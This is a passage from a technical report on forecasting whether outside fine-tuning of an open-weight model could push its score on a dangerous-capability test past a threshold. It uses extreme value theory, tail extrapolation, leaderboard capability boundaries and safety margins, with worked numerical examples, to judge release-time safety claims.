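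The price of assuming so little is that the upper limit soon disappears. A simple calculation shows why. The median best of N is the score that a single attempt stays below with probability 0.5^(1/N). All n of the developer's runs stay below it with probability

0.5^(n/N)

If the developer's runs are no better than the outsiders', then with 30 runs against 1,000 outside attempts, its highest score has a 98% chance of being lower than the median best outside score. To be 95% sure of at least matching that median, the developer would need 4.3 runs for every outside attempt, or about 4,300 in total. With 30 runs, it can be that sure against only six outside attempts.

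Predicting the effect of a single further run is more feasible. *Random Search Hyper-Parameter Tuning* (Navon and Bronstein, 2022) gives a formula for estimating how much one more run will raise the best score so far. For the five scores above, it predicts that a sixth run will add about 0.6 points on average. But the formula gives no weight to scores above the current best, so its prediction depends entirely on the gaps between scores the developer has already seen. The formula's error bound is also weak. For k runs, it is 6√(ln k / k) times the full scale, which exceeds the scale itself until k reaches about 190.

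### Three kinds of tail

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the highest or lowest of many values. Engineers use it to estimate, for example, the worst flood in 1,000 years from a few decades of records. Its central result is that as N grows, the distribution of the best of N, suitably rescaled, can settle into only one of three forms. Which one depends on the tail of the distribution that the individual values come from:

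- A bounded tail stops at a ceiling. The best score creeps towards the ceiling and cannot pass it.
- A thin tail has no ceiling, but high scores become rare quickly. In an exponential tail, for instance, each extra point makes a score rarer by the same factor. Normal distributions also belong here, although their tails fall off faster still.
- A heavy tail falls off slowly, so that doubling the distance above some starting point makes a score rarer only by a fixed factor, such as eight. A single attempt can then far exceed all the others.

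A related theorem describes all three with one formula. Above a high enough score u, the chance that an attempt exceeds u + x, given that it exceeds u, is approximately

(1 + ξx/s)^(−1/ξ)

This is the generalised Pareto distribution, with scale s and shape ξ. If ξ is negative, the tail ends at a ceiling of u + s/|ξ|. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes the exponential e^(−x/s). If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy.

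The shape of the tail affects the estimated best score far more for 1,000 attempts than for 30. Each distribution in the table has an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 4, like the scores on the invented test. The heavy-tailed one is a shifted Pareto distribution, in which scores at least twice as far out are eight times rarer.

| Distribution | Kind of tail | Chance that one attempt reaches 60 | Expected best of 30 | Expected best of 1,000 |
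|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Bounded | 0% | 56.5 | 56.9 |
| Normal | Thin | 0.6% | 58.2 | 63.0 |
| Shifted exponential | Thin | 3.0% | 62.0 | 75.9 |
| Shifted Pareto | Heavy | 2.0% | 62.6 | 106 |

The expected best scores under the exponential and Pareto distributions are less than a point apart after 30 runs but about 30 points apart after 1,000 attempts. No one could reliably use the best score from 30 runs to tell which distribution applies. Knowing whether the tail is thin or heavy isn't enough to predict the best score either, because the normal and exponential distributions are both thin-tailed and their expected best scores still differ by 13 points.

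A score of 106 is impossible on a test marked out of 100, so strictly speaking every such test has a bounded tail. But a ceiling at 100 helps little when the danger threshold is 60, because the scores could follow any of these curves between 50 and 70 and flatten out only much later.

Some evidence suggests that the upper tail is short when only the settings vary. Rezaei Balef, Vernade and Eggensperger (2025), in *Put CASH on Bandits*, studied software that automatically searches for good machine-learning settings. On four collections of benchmark tasks, they ran 200 tries per search for each type of model and repeated every search with 32 seeds. The scores bunched up near a maximum, with a long tail of poor results below it. Many settings did about equally well, and exceptional ones were rare.

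However, each type of model had its own maximum, and the type with the higher average did not always have the higher maximum. So every method can have a short tail while a mixture of methods has a long one. The fine-tunes on Hugging Face show both patterns. The best versions of Qwen2.5 7B clustered just above the official one, as they would if they were near a ceiling, but the best version of Mistral 7B was far ahead of its official version.

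### The noisy quadratic distribution

When runs differ only in their training settings, there is a geometric reason to expect the scores to have a particular kind of tail. Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, consider a random search, in which a researcher repeatedly trains with settings picked at random from fixed ranges and records the scores. These settings might include the learning rate, the number of examples per step and the length of training.

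The derivation first assumes that luck plays no part, so each combination of settings has one definite score and one combination is best. Near a smooth peak, almost any surface looks like an upside-down bowl, so the score falls with the square of the distance from the peak. To score within ε of the best, a combination must therefore lie within a distance of the peak proportional to √ε. With two settings, these combinations fill an ellipse whose area is proportional to ε. With γ settings, they fill a region whose volume is proportional to ε^(γ/2). Random picks are spread almost evenly over such a small region, so the chance of landing in it is proportional to its volume.

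This gives the quadratic distribution. If higher scores are better, the chance that a run scores above y is

((β − y)/(β − α))^(γ/2)

Real scores also depend on luck, such as the random seed. Lourie and colleagues add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, and call the result the noisy quadratic distribution. Its four parameters each describe something about the search:

| Parameter | Meaning when higher scores are better |
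|---|---|
| β | The average score of the best possible settings |
| α | The score where the fitted curve begins, which determines how much of the probability lies near the top |
| γ | The effective number of settings, which counts only those that affect the score near the peak |
| σ | The spread between runs that differ only in their seeds |

The larger the effective number of settings, γ, the more runs a search needs to get close to the best possible score, β. If β is 58, α is 38 and there is no noise, the chance that one run comes within two points of β is 10% when γ is 2, 1% when γ is 4 and 0.1% when γ is 6. Halving the remaining distance to β takes twice as many runs when γ is 2 and eight times as many when γ is 6. Without noise, the scores have a bounded tail with ξ equal to −2/γ, so as γ grows, ξ approaches zero and the search behaves more like one with an exponential tail.

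Lourie and colleagues tested the theory on three tasks, with 1,024 random combinations of settings for each. They trained a small Llama language model from scratch, fine-tuned the language model DeBERTaV3 to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and trained the image classifier ResNet18. The noisy quadratic matched the best 44% of results for Llama, 57% for DeBERTaV3 and 34% for ResNet18. This covered almost the whole curve of best score against number of tries, because even the best of a few runs usually falls in that top part of the distribution.

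They also checked the assumption about noise by retraining eight ResNet18 settings, from among the best to the very worst, 128 times each. The results were close to normally distributed for all but the worst setting. The standard deviation was higher for poor settings but soon levelled off at about 0.12 percentage points as the settings improved.

Those fits used all 1,024 runs. To test a smaller budget, the researchers drew 48 runs from each task, fitted the distribution to the better ones and compared its predictions with the full set. The central estimates were mostly smoother versions of those calculated directly from the 48 scores, without a fitted distribution. When the 48 runs were unrepresentative, both kinds of estimate were wrong in the same way.

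The benefit was in the confidence bands, which became uninformative after the best of eight without the theory but continued past the best of 48 with it. The narrower bands also contained the true curve wherever the wider ones did. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because it comes from one sample of 48 per task and the researchers chose by eye where the fitted part of the tail should begin. The bands were also at 80% confidence, so the chance that at least one of three independent bands misses the true curve is about 49%.

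In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) pretrained language models with 4 million to 268 million parameters. As the models grew, the effective number of settings fell towards one. The share of random combinations of settings that came close to the best possible result rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. If fine-tuning a much larger model works the same way, a developer could find near-optimal settings for a given recipe in a few runs, and outsiders would gain little by tuning the same recipe for longer.

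A different recipe could still give a better result. The noisy quadratic describes a single search with fixed training data, method and setting ranges, and β is the ceiling for that search only. In TamperBench, the best score with a much larger training set was higher than the best of 70 trials on the original data. A curve fitted to those 70 trials would have contained no information about the larger dataset. The theory also assumes that settings are picked at random, which the search program did not do.

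### Extending a line through the highest scores

Another approach is to extrapolate from the highest scores, without assuming anything about where the scores come from. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to predict how a model would behave across far more queries than its developer could test. Each query has some probability p of producing a particular unwanted answer, and they wanted to use a sample of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest p among up to 90,000.

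They first convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which spreads out the very small values. They then assume a thin tail in which the logarithm of S(ψ), the share of queries that score above ψ, falls along a straight line:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

To find a and b, they fit a line to the ten highest scores in the sample. The highest of M scores counts as a score that 1/(M + 1) of queries exceed, the next highest as one that 2/(M + 1) exceed, and so on. Setting S to 1/N and solving for ψ gives the forecast of the score that one query in N exceeds:

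forecast = −(ln N + b)/a

Each tenfold increase in N adds the same number of points. If one run in ten exceeds 55 and one in 100 exceeds 59, the line predicts that one in 1,000 will exceed 63.

Jones and colleagues compared this with a baseline that fits a normal distribution to all the scores, not just the highest (they call it log-normal because of how the scores are defined). The average error in forecasting the highest probability was 1.7 orders of magnitude for the line and 2.4 for the baseline, or factors of about 50 and 250. The line was within one order of magnitude 72% of the time, so a minority of very poor forecasts must account for much of its average error. It underestimated the true value in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. This last difference is probably the most important for a safety evaluator, since an underestimate makes a model look safer than it is.

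The line's accuracy depends on the real tail being straight. The next table shows the line's estimates for the four earlier distributions, calculated from their exact one-in-10 and one-in-100 scores to exclude sampling error.

| Distribution | One in 10 exceeds | One in 100 exceeds | Line's forecast for one in 1,000 | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 55.5 | 56.8 | 58.0 | 56.9 |
| Normal | 55.1 | 59.3 | 63.5 | 62.4 |
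| Shifted exponential | 55.2 | 64.4 | 73.6 | 73.6 |
| Shifted Pareto | 53.0 | 64.5 | 76.0 | 89.3 |

The line is exact for the exponential distribution and about one point too high for the uniform and normal distributions, but 13 points too low for the heavy-tailed one. A somewhat high forecast is tolerable in a safety case, so the line is a reasonable default if the developer has good reason to rule out a heavy tail.

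This method forecasts the score that one attempt in N exceeds, and the best of N attempts beats that score about 63% of the time. A developer who wants a score that the best of 1,000 attempts has only a 5% chance of beating has to forecast the score that one attempt in about 19,500 exceeds. On the invented test with normally distributed scores, that score is 65.5, compared with 62.4 for one attempt in 1,000.

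### What the follow-up studies found

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, identified three sources of error in the line's forecasts. The first is luck, which partly determines the ten highest scores in a sample even when the tail is perfectly straight. Under the standard way of assigning ranks to ten scores, this luck makes forecasts too high on average. The second is curvature, which can make the forecast too high or too low, as in the table above. The third is the absence from the sample of a rare kind of case that will occur later, which always makes the forecast too low.

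The third error is easy to imagine in fine-tuning. Suppose one outsider in 200 uses an unusual method that scores 65 on average, while everyone else averages 50, both with a standard deviation of 4. If the developer's 30 runs are a random sample of what outsiders do, there is an 86% chance that none of them uses the unusual method. In that case, a developer who correctly assumes that ordinary scores are normally distributed would estimate a best score of about 63 for 1,000 attempts. But about five of the 1,000 will use the unusual method, and the best score will average about 69. No way of fitting the 30 scores could reveal this, because they contain no information about the method.

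Schwarzer and Niekum found that forecasts can be too low in practice. Using real user prompts marked as toxic, they forecast the highest probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60. They propose training the model to make its tail easier to forecast, but this doesn't help with open weights because outsiders can train the model again.

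Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They measured how likely a model was to give a harmful answer to each of 7,725 queries, used a random 30% of the queries to predict the worst case among the other 70%, and found the predictions reliable. But the group they predicted was only 2.3 times as large as the sample. The queries were also 25 rewordings each of 309 originals, so many queries in the sample would have had near-duplicates in the other group. A developer going from 30 runs to 1,000 attempts has to extrapolate by a factor of 33, to attempts that may be quite unlike its own.

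None of these papers on the noisy quadratic or the straight line reports a test on fine-tuning by separate actors. The DeBERTaV3 experiment comes closest, with 1,024 fine-tunes of one model, but a single team chose the data, the method and the ranges of the settings. Jones and colleagues forecast a fixed model's behaviour on new queries, assuming that these come from the same distribution as the sample. Separate actors who read one another's work and switch to whatever succeeds would break that assumption. Both methods are reasonable to borrow, but their published error rates do not apply to fine-tuning by separate actors.

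### A procedure for making the forecast

A developer or outside evaluator could combine these methods as follows.

1. **Fix the target before looking at the scores.** Write down the range of N, the danger threshold and the acceptable chance that the best outside attempt exceeds the forecast. For a 5% chance, forecast the score that one attempt in 19.5 × N exceeds.

2. **Choose which runs to use.** They should vary in data and method, and none should depend on the results of another. Where several runs differ only in their seeds, keep one of them at random. Leave out pilot winners, which score too high on average to represent outside attempts.

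3. **Retest every run that might affect the tail on fresh questions.** This removes the selection effect from the highest scores. Because measurement error remains in the new scores and makes the tail look longer than it is, use as many questions as possible.

4. **Estimate the best of N within the sample.** Use Tang and colleagues' formula for every N up to the number of runs, with Lourie and colleagues' 2023 confidence bands. This part of the curve doesn't depend on an assumption about the tail, so any forecast should agree with it.

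5. **Plot the highest scores against the logarithm of their rarity.** An exponential tail gives a straight line. A line that flattens towards the top suggests a lighter tail or a ceiling, while one that steepens suggests a heavier tail. The scale also matters, since a tail that looks straight in percentage points may curve after a transformation like the one Jones and colleagues use.

6. **Fit several tails.** At a minimum, fit a normal distribution to the successful runs and a straight line to the ten highest scores. If the runs came from a random search with fixed data and method, fit a noisy quadratic too, but use it only to estimate how far that recipe could go.

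7. **Test the forecast on the runs in hand.** Pick ten of the 30 runs at random, forecast the best of 30 from them, compare it with the actual best, and repeat with other random picks. This is a mild test, because it extrapolates only by a factor of three and every repeat has the same highest score as its answer.

8. **Report a range, and the largest N that the evidence supports.** Give the forecast under each tail that the data do not rule out, with its statistical error.

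The last step often gives an uncomfortable answer. On the invented test, if the acceptable chance of a crossing is 5%, the inability argument holds for up to eight outside attempts assuming a normal tail, but for only one assuming an exponential tail.

Statistical error widens the range further. Suppose the tail is exponential, and the developer uses the ten highest of 30 runs to forecast the score that one attempt in 1,000 exceeds. Even an efficient estimate has a standard error of about seven points. A developer that assumes a normal distribution and uses all 30 runs gets a standard error of less than two points for the expected best of 1,000. The extra precision comes from the assumption, so it is only as reliable as the evidence that the scores are normal.

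More runs reduce the error only slowly. An exponential tail fitted to the 30 highest of 300 scores still has a standard error of over three points. Lourie and colleagues' 2026 study shows a similar problem with curves that predict a large model's performance from that of smaller models. Estimates from separate samples, each with 128 runs at each of four model sizes, were similar near the data but varied widely on where performance would level off.

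### When not to trust the forecast

Some problems show up in the runs themselves.

| Sign | Likely cause | Likely error in the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| The highest scores rise above the fitted line | A heavier tail than assumed | Too low |
| The highest scores level off below the fitted line | A lighter tail or a ceiling | Too high |
| The best runs all share one unusual dataset, method or team | A rare kind of attempt that the sample barely covers | Too low |
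| Dropping the best run, or fitting five or fifteen scores instead of ten, moves the forecast by several points | Too few runs | Either way |
| A noisy quadratic fits only the last few scores of a random search, or none | The search may not have reached the best settings | Too low |
| Forecasts from part of the sample usually fall short of the actual best | The wrong tail | Too low |

The absence of these signs is only mildly reassuring when there are few runs. With 30 runs, the highest scores will often fall close to a straight line even if the tail is curved. Jones and colleagues used at least 100 queries for every forecast, and they suggest that even their samples may have been too small to show the extreme tail.

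Known gaps in the developer's own work, such as those Wallace and colleagues acknowledged in the gpt-oss study, are also reasons to distrust its forecast. If a developer can name a plausible method that none of its runs used, its forecast applies only to attempts without that method. The developer should either make some runs with the method or state the exclusion next to the forecast.

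## Reading a ceiling from earlier released models

A developer's runs can't include a method that nobody on its staff thought of, but outsiders may already have used that method on an earlier model. To learn from their results, an evaluator can either fit a curve to the scores of thousands of earlier fine-tuned models, or measure how far outsiders beat the developer in the past and assume they will do so again.

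### The capability boundary

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked what score people can reach by further training a model, given the computing power used to pretrain it. They used about 5,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that closed in March 2025, and tested about 2,400 more. The six tests covered following instructions (IFEval), hard competition mathematics (MATH Level 5), graduate-level science (GPQA), academic knowledge (MMLU-Pro) and general reasoning (BBH and MUSR).

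The researchers measured pretraining compute in floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic. A common estimate is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10^24 operations.

For each test, they estimated the 0.98 quantile of scores at each level of compute, which they call the capability boundary. Ordinary regression would give the average score instead. To get a quantile, they used quantile regression, which penalises errors unequally. If y is a model's score and q is the height of the curve at that model's compute, the penalty (called the pinball loss) is

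0.98 × (y − q) if the model scores above the curve

0.02 × (q − y) if it scores below

Suppose 100 models have the same compute, with 98 below the curve and two above. Raising the curve by a small amount increases the penalty for the models below by 98 × 0.02 = 1.96 times that amount and reduces the penalty for the two above by 2 × 0.98 = 1.96 times that amount, so moving the curve slightly doesn't reduce the total penalty. If three of the 100 models were above the curve, raising it would reduce the total.

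The curve itself is S-shaped:

q(z) = y₀ + L / (1 + e^(−(a + βz)))

Here z is the base-10 logarithm of compute, y₀ is the lowest level of the curve and y₀ + L is the highest. The researchers don't allow β to be negative, so more compute never lowers the boundary. At 10^24 operations, they estimate the boundary at 83% on IFEval and 54% on MATH Level 5. For typical models, median curves fitted to the same data give only 54% and 21%.

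Zhang and colleagues round off the pinball loss's sharp corner, where y equals q, to make the calculation stable. Under the rounded loss, a model just below the curve counts as partly above it, which pushes the curve up. On the invented test, the true 0.98 quantile is 58.2, but the rounded loss would give about 61, which only one score in 400 exceeds. An evaluator who uses this method should count how many earlier models lie above the curve before calling it a 0.98 quantile.

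### How well the curves predicted later models

To see whether a boundary lasts, the researchers sorted the leaderboard models into four periods, ending in June, September and December 2024 and March 2025. They fitted a curve to each of the first three periods and checked it against the next. The curve's coverage is the share of newer models that score below it, which should be 98% if the boundary hasn't moved.

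Coverage was within two percentage points of the intended 98% on four of the six tests: BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MUSR. That margin is loose, because coverage of 96% would mean that twice as many models beat the curve as intended. On these four tests, the curve erred by being too high. Fewer than 1% of the newer models beat it, perhaps partly because of the rounded loss. The coverage error averaged 2.2 points over all six tests, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute.

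The ceiling in mathematics kept rising. The curve from earlier models was too low in all three comparisons, and nearly 5% of the newer models beat it. The instruction-following curve was also too low, but mainly in the first comparison.

A separate analysis by model size shows how far a ceiling can move. For models with 13 billion parameters, Zhang and colleagues estimate that the 0.98 quantile of scores rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro between the earliest and latest models in their data. Developers have trained newer models of a given size on more text, which probably explains some of the increase and is a reason to compare models by compute instead of size.

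The official base models were already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but well below it in mathematics and instruction following, so further training seems to improve knowledge less than reasoning. If the same is true of dangerous skills, a test of biological facts may have a steadier ceiling than a test of working out why an experiment failed.

The researchers also compared the leaderboard curves with their 2,400 newly tested models, released between April 2024 and March 2026. The curves stayed above the best new scores, with the main exceptions again in mathematics. This result is suspiciously good, because if the new models were like the old ones, about 48 of them should have beaten a true 0.98 quantile on each test. The curves may be too high, or the new sample may be weaker. Many of the new models were the most-liked ones on Hugging Face that worked with the testing software, and Kahana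 and colleagues found that the best versions of a model are often unpopular.

### Comparing a developer's score with the ceiling

These curves describe public tests, and a ceiling in mathematics is weak evidence about one in biological weapons. An evaluator should therefore run the dangerous-capability test on earlier fine-tuned models, fit a curve to those scores, and read off the boundary at the new model's compute. A subset of the earlier models can be enough. Zhang and colleagues got nearly the same curves with about 20% of the resources needed to test every model, by choosing models that covered the range of compute evenly and were most informative about the curve's shape. On GPQA and MUSR, 5% was enough.

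Suppose the boundary for the new model is 58 and the developer's run scored 50. About 2% of earlier models with similar compute scored 58 or higher, often on a much smaller budget. Weak elicitation is the most likely explanation for the eight-point gap, and the developer should try other data and methods before relying on its score.

The model may also be weak for its training compute, perhaps because its developer filtered the pretraining text, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. To tell the two explanations apart, the evaluator can compare the new model before fine-tuning with earlier base models trained with similar compute. If it lags behind them, at least part of the shortfall comes from the model. If it matches them and falls behind only after fine-tuning, the developer's recipe is probably the cause.

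A developer score of 58 would be much better evidence of serious effort, but it wouldn't show that outsiders will stay below 60. It would only mean the developer had matched the top 2% of earlier attempts.

### From the best of 50 to the best of 1,000

One score in 50 exceeds the 0.98 quantile, so that quantile corresponds roughly to the best of 50 attempts. For 1,000 attempts, the evaluator needs the 0.999 quantile. On the invented test, the 0.98 quantile is 58.2 and the 0.999 quantile is 62.4, and the danger threshold of 60 lies between them. An evaluator who used the 0.98 quantile would conclude that the model was safe, although at least one of 1,000 attempts is almost certain to reach 60.

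Zhang and colleagues had good reasons to stop there. The highest score rises with the number of models tested, and it can depend on one odd result. For example, Benchmaxx, a model built on a one-billion-parameter Llama model, scored 83% on BBH and 48% on MATH Level 5, while the next-best models on the same base scored 36% and 8%. The researchers didn't investigate why, but they note that isolated spikes like this can come from overfitting to a test or from leaked questions.

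They wanted to know what a competent team could reliably achieve "without assuming arbitrarily many parallel bets". That is the right question for a company planning its budget, but a safety evaluator has to assume many parallel attempts, because many teams can fine-tune an openly released model. The evaluator should retest outliers on fresh questions and keep those whose results replicate.

The 0.999 quantile is hard to estimate because only about seven of 7,000 models would score above it, spread over every level of compute. Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Kaji (2016), in *Extremal Quantile Regression*, give a rule of thumb that ordinary error bars need about 30 observations beyond the quantile for each coefficient, or 15 to 20 in favourable cases. The S-shaped curve has four coefficients, so if the rule carries over to it, the 0.98 quantile needs about 6,000 models and the 0.999 quantile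 about 120,000.

An example from finance shows how unstable such estimates can be. Chernozhukov and colleagues used 1,738 days of returns to study how earlier market movements affected the worst 0.5% of days for Citigroup's shares. That 0.5% amounted to fewer than nine days. The direct estimate of the effect of an earlier fall in the share price was −2.2, while an estimate extrapolated from less extreme days was −4.8.

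Velthoen, Dombry and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient boosting for extreme quantile regression*, also warn that ordinary quantile regression performs poorly this far out, and fit a generalised Pareto tail whose scale and shape can depend on the predictors. This is the same kind of tail that a developer might fit to its own runs, but here the starting point is a boundary based on many earlier models. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, give the general formula for moving from one high quantile to a higher one. From 0.98 to 0.999, the share of scores above the line falls by a factor of 20, so

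0.999 quantile ≈ 0.98 quantile + (s/ξ) × (20^ξ − 1)

where s and ξ are the scale and shape of the tail above the 0.98 quantile. When ξ is zero, the added part becomes s × ln 20, or about 3s. On the invented test, s is about 1.5 points.

| Shape ξ | Kind of tail | Estimated 0.999 quantile |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | Bounded | 61.2 |
| 0 | Exponential | 62.7 |
| 0.3 | Heavy | 65.5 |

All three estimates are above 60, so the evaluator could reject the inability argument without knowing the shape of the tail. If the boundary were 54, the estimates would run from 57 to 61, and the conclusion would depend on the shape.

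### Where the fitted ceiling can mislead

Compute is only a rough proxy for a model's ability. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) points out that each model family converts compute into scores at its own rate. It instead predicts performance from a few underlying abilities, estimated from a model's results on standard tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that this method predicts scores more accurately than compute or parameter count does. An evaluator could also plot the boundary against general ability rather than compute.

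The relationship with compute can also be weak or unstable. In the public results for frontier models that Zhang and colleagues examined, the ceiling rose with compute on GPQA but not on two mathematics tests. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) found in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* that such trends can differ dramatically between experimental set-ups, even with the same training text and task. They advise researchers to check that the trend exists in their own data. Zhang and colleagues also checked their leaderboard curves only at levels of compute that both periods covered, so their check does not extend to a new model that used more compute than any earlier one.

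New training methods are harder to allow for. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a new kind of recipe could raise the boundary. This would show up as too many models above the curve in the next period, which is too late for an open-weight release. Their leaderboard checks also covered only the next period, while people may go on modifying an open-weight model for years.

Finally, most people who upload models aren't trying to do well on a dangerous-capability test. Suppose only one upload in 20 is a serious attempt at the skill, and those uploads are the best 5%. A ceiling set at the 0.98 quantile of all uploads would then be only the 0.6 quantile of the serious ones, so 40% of serious attempts would beat it. An evaluator can reduce this problem by fitting the curve only to models trained for related work, but this leaves fewer scores for estimating the tail.

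### Adding the past gap

A simpler method needs only a few earlier models. The evaluator takes one of the developer's earlier open-weight models and a harmless skill related to the dangerous one, such as finding mistakes in ordinary laboratory protocols. The developer fine-tunes that model for the skill as hard as it would in a safety test. The evaluator then finds the best outside version, retests it on fresh questions, and adds its lead to the developer's score on the new model:

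estimated best outside score = new developer score + past gap

Suppose the developer reached 62 with the earlier model and the best outsider reached 69, a gap of seven points. If the developer's new model scores 50 on the dangerous-capability test, adding that gap gives an estimate of 57, three points below the threshold.

That estimate depends on a single gap. If two other earlier models had gaps of 4 and 12 points, the estimates would be 54 and 62, and 62 is over the threshold. Even adding the largest gap isn't especially cautious. If the new gap is exchangeable with the three past ones, it has a 25% chance of being the largest of the four. Getting that chance down to 5% would take 19 earlier models, more than most developers have released.

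This method has an advantage over formulas for independent attempts because the past gap comes from what outsiders did, so it already reflects copying, building on one another's models and unusual methods. But the comparison is fair only if the developer limits itself to methods that were available when outsiders were working on the earlier model. Otherwise, it could copy the most successful outside attempt and make the gap disappear.

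The number of attempts should also be similar for both skills. If 200 people worked on the harmless skill and the evaluator expects 1,000 attempts at the dangerous one, the past gap is probably too small. On the invented test, the expected best of 1,000 attempts is about two points higher than the expected best of 200, which would raise the estimate from 57 to 59.

A gap between two high scores is hard to apply to a model that scores near the middle of the range. In mathematics, the best Llama version that Kahana and colleagues tested scored 96.0%, 12.8 points above the official one. If a developer's new model scores 50%, adding the same number of points gives about 63%. But the best Llama version also had nearly five times the official version's odds of answering correctly, and multiplying the new model's odds by the same factor gives 83%. Past gaps are therefore most useful when the developer's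 earlier scores were close to its new one.

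## Writing and judging the safety claim

A developer that wants to release an open-weight model might write, "Our fine-tuned model scored 52, below the danger threshold of 60." This describes one run by the developer, but the inability argument is about the runs of everyone else who fine-tunes the model. The score is weak evidence even about the developer's own runs. If scores across those runs have a standard deviation of 4, a single score of 52 gives a 95% confidence interval for their average of about 44 to 60.

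A claim that a reviewer can check has to state whose attempts count, how many the developer expects, over what period, which tail it assumes, and how likely it is that any attempt reaches the threshold. On the invented test, a developer that had paid 30 separate teams to make one run each might write:

> Over three years, we expect 40 to 200 outside attempts that could raise this score and whose results could reach someone who would misuse them. Our 30 runs averaged 50, with a standard deviation of 4. If outside attempts are independent and follow the same normal distribution, the chance that at least one reaches 60 is 22% for 40 attempts and 71% for 200. If the tail is exponential, the chance is 71% for 40 attempts and over 99% for 200.

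Both statements could describe the same model, since one of the 30 teams could easily have scored 52. Only the short one sounds like a reason to release the model. Even the long one leaves out the statistical error. With 30 runs, the standard deviation could plausibly be from about 3.2 to 5.4. Over that range, the chance that at least one of 40 normally distributed attempts reaches 60 rises from 3.5% to 73%.

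### Which assumptions would support release

Suppose the developer and its reviewer agree to accept a 5% chance that at least one outside attempt scores 60 or higher. How much risk to accept is a policy question that they can't settle with statistics. The next table shows how the chance depends on the distribution of outsiders' scores.

| Outside average | Standard deviation | Tail | Chance with 40 attempts | Chance with 200 attempts |
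|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 | Normal | 22% | 71% |
| 50 | 4 | Exponential | 71% | 99.8% |
| 50 | 3 | Normal | 1.7% | 8% |
| 46 | 4 | Normal | 0.9% | 4.5% |
| 46 | 4 | Exponential | 36% | 89% |

The inability argument holds over the whole range of 40 to 200 attempts only if outsiders average 46 and the tail is normal. If they average 50 with a standard deviation of 3, it holds for up to about 120 attempts. If the tail is exponential, the argument fails in every case shown.

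To show that outsiders average 46, the developer could ask ten teams with ordinary resources to fine-tune the model and compare their scores with its own 30 runs. If the teams averaged four points lower, the 95% confidence interval for the developer's lead would run from about one point to seven. The chance of a crossing in 200 attempts would be 0.2% with a seven-point lead and 45% with a one-point lead. Ten teams could therefore show that the developer is ahead, but not that its lead is large enough to make a crossing unlikely.

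More runs would help determine the shape of the tail. If 100 runs with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 4 produced no score of 60 or above, an exponential tail would be hard to believe, because it would give that result only 5% of the time, compared with 54% for a normal tail. If one of the 100 runs did reach 60, and did so again on fresh questions, the inability argument would have failed and the developer would not need to estimate the tail.

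Neither experiment would reveal a method that none of the teams had thought of. Results from earlier models are the best check for such methods. If outsiders beat the developer's own score on a comparable earlier model by 12 points, a reviewer should doubt any calculation that gives a 10-point gain only a small chance this time.

### Safety margins

Many evaluators use a simpler rule and require the measured score to fall below the danger threshold by a set amount, called a safety margin. METR suggested a margin in an example evaluation protocol to cover improvements that the developer might make before its next evaluation, or that "malicious or reckless external actors" might make, particularly if they stole the weights. In March 2024, METR published an experiment to estimate how large those improvements might be.

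METR tested versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 as agents, using a program that let the model take a series of actions with tools such as a command line. The 195 tasks included programming, repairing servers, simple hacking and web research. With a basic agent program, GPT-4 succeeded on 5% of the tasks before fine-tuning, and the version OpenAI had fine-tuned by June 2023 succeeded on 30%. METR then added better tools and prompts, and trained a second model on 8,947 human ratings to pick the best of eight proposed actions at each step. The success rate rose to 38%, but the gain was not statistically significant.

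OpenAI's own fine-tuning had therefore improved performance about as much as the move from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4, and METR's further work had improved it much less. METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to make a model dramatically more capable after competent fine-tuning to act as an agent, though it expected "substantial headroom to remain". METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service, which allowed a limited kind of training. The tasks did not focus on dangerous skills, and the models are now very old.

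The eight-point gain also came from only one team, so it is weak evidence of what the best of many teams would gain. METR saw some signs of variation between teams. Two publicly available agent programs did noticeably worse than METR's own basic agent program running on the same model.

The required margin depends on the number of attempts, the spread of their scores and the tail of the score distribution. The table below shows how far the average outside score must be from the threshold to keep the chance that any attempt crosses it at 5%.

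| Outside attempts | Normal tail, standard deviation 2 | Normal tail, standard deviation 4 | Exponential tail, standard deviation 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 points | 6.6 points | 8.0 points |
| 10 | 5.1 | 10.3 | 17.1 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 13.1 | 26.3 |
| 1,000 | 7.8 | 15.5 | 35.5 |
| 10,000 | 8.8 | 17.6 | 44.7 |

A fixed margin of ten points would be more than enough for 10,000 attempts if the standard deviation were 2. If it were 4, the same margin would cover only eight attempts with a normal tail and one with an exponential tail. An eight-point margin, the size of METR's gain, would cover two attempts with a normal tail and a standard deviation of 4. With a normal tail, getting the standard deviation wrong by a factor of two changes the required margin more than getting the number of attempts wrong by a factor of ten.

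The developer must also state which score it measures the margin from. On the invented test, the best of its 30 runs would score about 58 on average. To cover 1,000 attempts, the developer would need a margin of only about seven points from its best run, compared with 15.5 from the average. If the developer has only one run, that run could fall anywhere in the distribution, so no fixed margin suits it well.

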